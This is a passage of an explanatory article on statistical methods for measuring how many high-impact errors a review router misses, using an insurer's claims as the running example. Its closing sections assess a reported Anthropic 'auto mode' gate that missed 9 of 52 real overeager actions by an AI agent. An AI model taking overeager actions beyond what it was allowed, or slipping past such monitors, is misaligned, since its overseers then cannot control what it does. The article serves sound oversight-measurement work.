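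*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that legal teams have often used a sample of 2,399 documents, which estimates elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. For the insurer, 2 percentage points is 1,900 claims. Even if a sample of 2,399 passed claims contained no high-impact errors, there could be up to 119 among all the passed claims. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors and commentators for implying that such samples estimate recall with the same margin of error.

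Repeating the test makes it less reliable. Under the "accept on zero" rule, the team stops if the sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise, it adds the sample to the training data, continues the review and tests again. Lewis and colleagues point out that this process is likely to stop when a sample happens to look better than the whole collection. An insurer that audits 1,000 claims has a 73% chance of a clean result the first time. If retraining changes nothing, the chance of at least one clean result rises to about 93% after two attempts and 98% after three. The insurer should set the number of audits in advance and publish every result, including failures. Courts have sanctioned parties that fell short of their stated recall targets.

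### Planted test cases

The insurer can create errors instead of searching for rare ones. Suppose senior handlers write 200 seriously wrong refusals, mix them in with ordinary claims, and stop the letters from going out. If the router sends 160 of them to review, its estimated recall is 160 ÷ 200, or 80%. The test is inexpensive and fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. If handlers enter the cases at the start of the process, the test can also reveal exemptions that keep some cases from reaching the router.

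The method assumes that planted errors are as hard to detect as real ones, but people can plant only mistakes they have thought of. Real misses may come from a clause everyone has misunderstood, or from cases where the decision system was confidently wrong.

The mistake can be large. If the insurer assumes that the router catches 80% of all high-impact errors, and the router has caught 10 real ones, the insurer would estimate a total of 10 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5, and therefore two or three missed errors. The router actually missed 30. This is why Ghanem recommends comparing the miss rate on planted errors with the miss rate on errors the system itself produced.

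Security researchers also use planted flaws. Ghanem reports that AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) in the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. But nobody knows how many real flaws they missed, so we can't assume they found 86% of the real ones.

Planted cases can reveal a router's weaknesses, but a router that catches every obvious planted error may still miss real ones. The insurer can make the test harder by copying errors found in audits and appeals and changing the names, dates and amounts. It should leave out errors that the router found, because the router already catches those kinds.

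### Capture-recapture

Two imperfect detectors can reveal how many errors both have missed. Biologists developed the method to count wild animals, by marking those they catch and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If detector A finds *a* errors, detector B finds *b*, and both find *m* of the same ones, the estimated total is given by a formula that *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies to death records:

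total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

Over two and a half months, the insurer's system makes about 100 high-impact errors. Suppose two new detectors check all the claims from that period, and handlers confirm the errors the detectors flag. A finds 60 errors, B finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. A therefore finds 30 of B's 50, or 60%. If A also finds 60% of all errors, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. The detectors find 80 different errors between them, so both miss about 20.

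Chapman's version of the formula reduces bias in small samples. *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives this version with a 95% confidence interval. In this example, the estimate is 99 errors, with an interval of 84 to 115.

Both formulas assume that the detectors find errors independently and that every error is equally easy to find. If the detectors tend to find the same errors, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. Suppose the system had made 150 errors, 50 of which neither detector could find. The detectors would still find 60 and 50, with 30 in common, and the estimate would still be 100. The confidence interval would also be the same, because it covers only chance variation.

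The insurer can't rule this out by checking its data. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work explaining that neither assumption can be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, which lets analysts examine the dependence between pairs. A third detector would still not reveal errors that none of the three can find.

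Sources can also overlap too little, and with no overlap the formula divides by zero. For example, the insurer can't apply the formula to its reviews and appeals, because customers rarely appeal a refusal that a handler has already corrected.

A random audit solves the independence problem by design. In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the second source is a random sample drawn without regard to the first. The estimate in the simplest case is:

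total = errors found by the first source + (errors found only by the sample ÷ chance of being sampled)

In the insurer's larger audit, each of the 3,000 refusals like claim B had a 20% chance of being among the 600 sampled. The router had found 10 high-impact errors and the audit found another 6, so the estimated total is 10 + 6 ÷ 0.2 = 40. Recall is therefore about 25%, with a range of roughly 13% to 48%, if the other 92,000 claims contain no high-impact errors. An unusual router failure doesn't bias this estimate, but the estimate does depend on the auditors judging each claim correctly.

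*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the random sample after the first source has finished, so that the sample can't affect who appears in that source. For the insurer, this means choosing the claims to audit after the router has scored them. Otherwise, somebody might handle those claims more carefully than usual.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

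The insurer may also want to choose a threshold that keeps future misses below a limit. Conformal risk control does this using past cases with known answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove that it works with any model, even a badly calibrated one. For a router, the rule is to choose the highest risk-score threshold that satisfies:

(*m* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

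Here *n* is the number of known high-impact errors in the test set, *m* is the number that score below the threshold, and *α* is the highest acceptable miss rate. With 99 errors and a 5% limit, at most four can score below the threshold, because (4 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) is 5%. Adding 1 to both counts allows for the possibility that the router misses the next error. A 5% limit requires a test set with at least 19 errors, and with exactly 19, the router can't miss any.

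The guarantee is an average over all the test sets the insurer could have drawn and over the next error, so the chosen threshold can still have a miss rate above 5%. If many insurers each set a threshold just low enough to catch all 19 errors in their own test set, about 38% of them would have a true miss rate above 5%, and about 14% would have one above 10%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of each growth's area on average. When they used 1,000 images to set the threshold, the miss rate averaged 9.9% over 1,000 random splits of the data. Splitting the data at random made the images used to set the threshold similar to those used for testing, but an insurer can't ensure that next year's claims will resemble the ones it used to set its threshold.

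The guarantee requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having the same joint probability distribution in any order. In practice, the order of the cases should not help anyone tell an old case from a new one. If a tenth of next year's high-impact errors come from a new landslide policy and the router misses them all, a 5% miss rate on the others becomes 14.5% overall. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight old cases when only the mix of claims has changed, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops a version for data that are not exchangeable, but neither method can supply the right answers to a new kind of claim.

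Selection causes the same problem. The original router flagged 10 of the insurer's 13 known high-impact errors, so a threshold set mainly on their high scores would look safe but miss most of the high-impact errors that the router passed. The insurer needs a random sample of all high-impact errors, including those the router passed.

The number of misses must also never increase when the router's threshold for review is lowered. This holds if a miss is an error that the router doesn't send to review, because a lower threshold can only send more decisions. It may not hold if the insurer counts errors that survive review, since a longer queue could tire the reviewers and lead them to overlook more errors. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) states that the standard guarantee can fail "arbitrarily badly" when this condition isn't met, and provides guarantees for methods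 whose results are stable enough.

A router may also need two thresholds, one for the chance of error and one for the money at stake. *CARE* (2026), which checks AI summaries of medical documents, uses ordinary conformal risk control to set a single threshold. To set two together, it uses Learn-Then-Test, which tests possible settings and accounts for the number of tests.

A threshold that catches 95% of high-impact errors might flag more claims than the insurer can review, such as 40,000 a month when it has budgeted for 5,000. The router can also meet a limit on the average miss rate while missing every error of one type. The insurer could set a threshold for each type and use the most cautious one, but a 5% limit would then require at least 19 known errors of every type.

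### Certifying 95% recall

To claim with 95% confidence that a particular router catches at least 95% of high-impact errors, the insurer needs 59 test errors without a miss. If true recall were exactly 95%, the chance of catching all 59 would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.9%

With 58 errors, the chance is 5.1%, which is slightly too high. The rule that Lewis and colleagues use for legal documents gives the same number. If the insurer decided before the test to allow one miss, the requirement rises to 93 errors. Certifying 99% recall takes 299 errors without a miss.

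A good router can easily fail the test. If its true recall is 99%, it has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59 errors. A larger test that allows a few misses is less likely to reject it.

The main difficulty is finding the 59 errors. High-impact errors occur in 40 of every 100,000 decisions, so a random search would take about 147,500 reviews, which would use more than two years of the insurer's review budget and cost nearly $3 million. In a category where one decision in 100 is a high-impact error, the search would take about 5,900 reviews and cost about $118,000, but the certificate would cover only that category. Using planted cases would be much cheaper, but the certificate would then cover recall only for planted errors.

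### Reading a reported miss rate

Anthropic reported in March that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or 9 of them. The Wilson formula gives a confidence interval for a proportion like this:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. Another gate with a reported miss rate of 12% on 52 similar actions might therefore be no better. Anthropic would need about 1,400 actions to estimate a rate near 17% to within 2 percentage points.

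The interval covers only chance variation, so it doesn't account for the overeager actions that nobody noticed.

Publishing counts as well as percentages would make such figures easier to check. Anthropic reported a 6.6% miss rate for the first filter on the same 52 actions. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses. It might be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

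### Counting harm instead of errors

Ordinary recall gives an underpaid hotel bill the same weight as a family left without housing. Harm-weighted recall is the share of the total potential harm from errors that the router sends to review:

harm-weighted recall = harm from errors sent to review ÷ harm from all errors

If an ordinary error costs $200 and a high-impact one costs $50,000, the insurer's original router sends errors costing $858,000 to review, out of a total of $2,392,000.

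| Arrangement | Overall recall | Recall for high-impact errors | Harm-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original router | 90% | 25% | 36% |
| Budget split between the stakes rule, router and random sample | 73% | 80% | 79% |

To estimate the harm from missed errors, the insurer multiplies the harm from each error found in the audit by the number of claims that the audited claim represents, then adds the results. A single large error can account for most of the total.

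The measure also depends on how the insurer values harm. If a high-impact error costs $10,000 instead of $50,000, the original router's harm-weighted recall rises from 36% to 58% even though it flags the same claims. The insurer should therefore settle its harm estimates before testing and report recall separately for each level of severity. If reviewers correct only 80% of each kind of error they see, the original arrangement prevents 29% of the harm instead of 36%.

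### What a report on a router should state

There seems to be no established standard for reporting a router's misses. The table shows what a credible report might contain, using the insurer's original router and the larger audit of refusals like claim B.

| Item | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Decisions covered | All 100,000 in the month, with no exemptions |
| High-impact error | A wrong decision that would cause serious or irreversible harm, with examples and dollar values fixed in advance |
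| Software | Versions of the claims model and router, with the dates of any changes |
| Review | 5,000 claims, 1,800 errors (10 high-impact) and 3,200 false alarms |
| Audit sample | 600 of 3,000 passed refusals of emergency housing and 400 of 92,000 other passed claims, drawn at random after scoring |
| Auditors | Two senior handlers per claim, neither of whom saw the proposed decision |
| High-impact errors found in the audit | 6 among the housing refusals and none among the other claims |
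| Estimated high-impact misses | 30 among the housing refusals (11 to 65) and 0 among the other claims (0 to 690) |
| Recall for high-impact errors | 25%, or 13% to 48% if the other claims contain none |
| Harm-weighted recall | 36%, using $200 and $50,000 per error |

The report should also give the reviewers' accuracy, how long cases wait, and what happens if nobody reviews them in time. If the insurer used planted cases, it should list those results separately and say who wrote them. It should publish a new report after any change to the claims model or the router, because the old miss rate may no longer apply.

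Anthropic's March report on auto mode meets several of these requirements. It gives sample sizes, false alarm rates and the source of the 52 actions, and it separates real actions from synthetic ones. It doesn't give confidence intervals or the results of a random audit of the actions auto mode allowed. Such an audit might take thousands of reviews to find a few misses.
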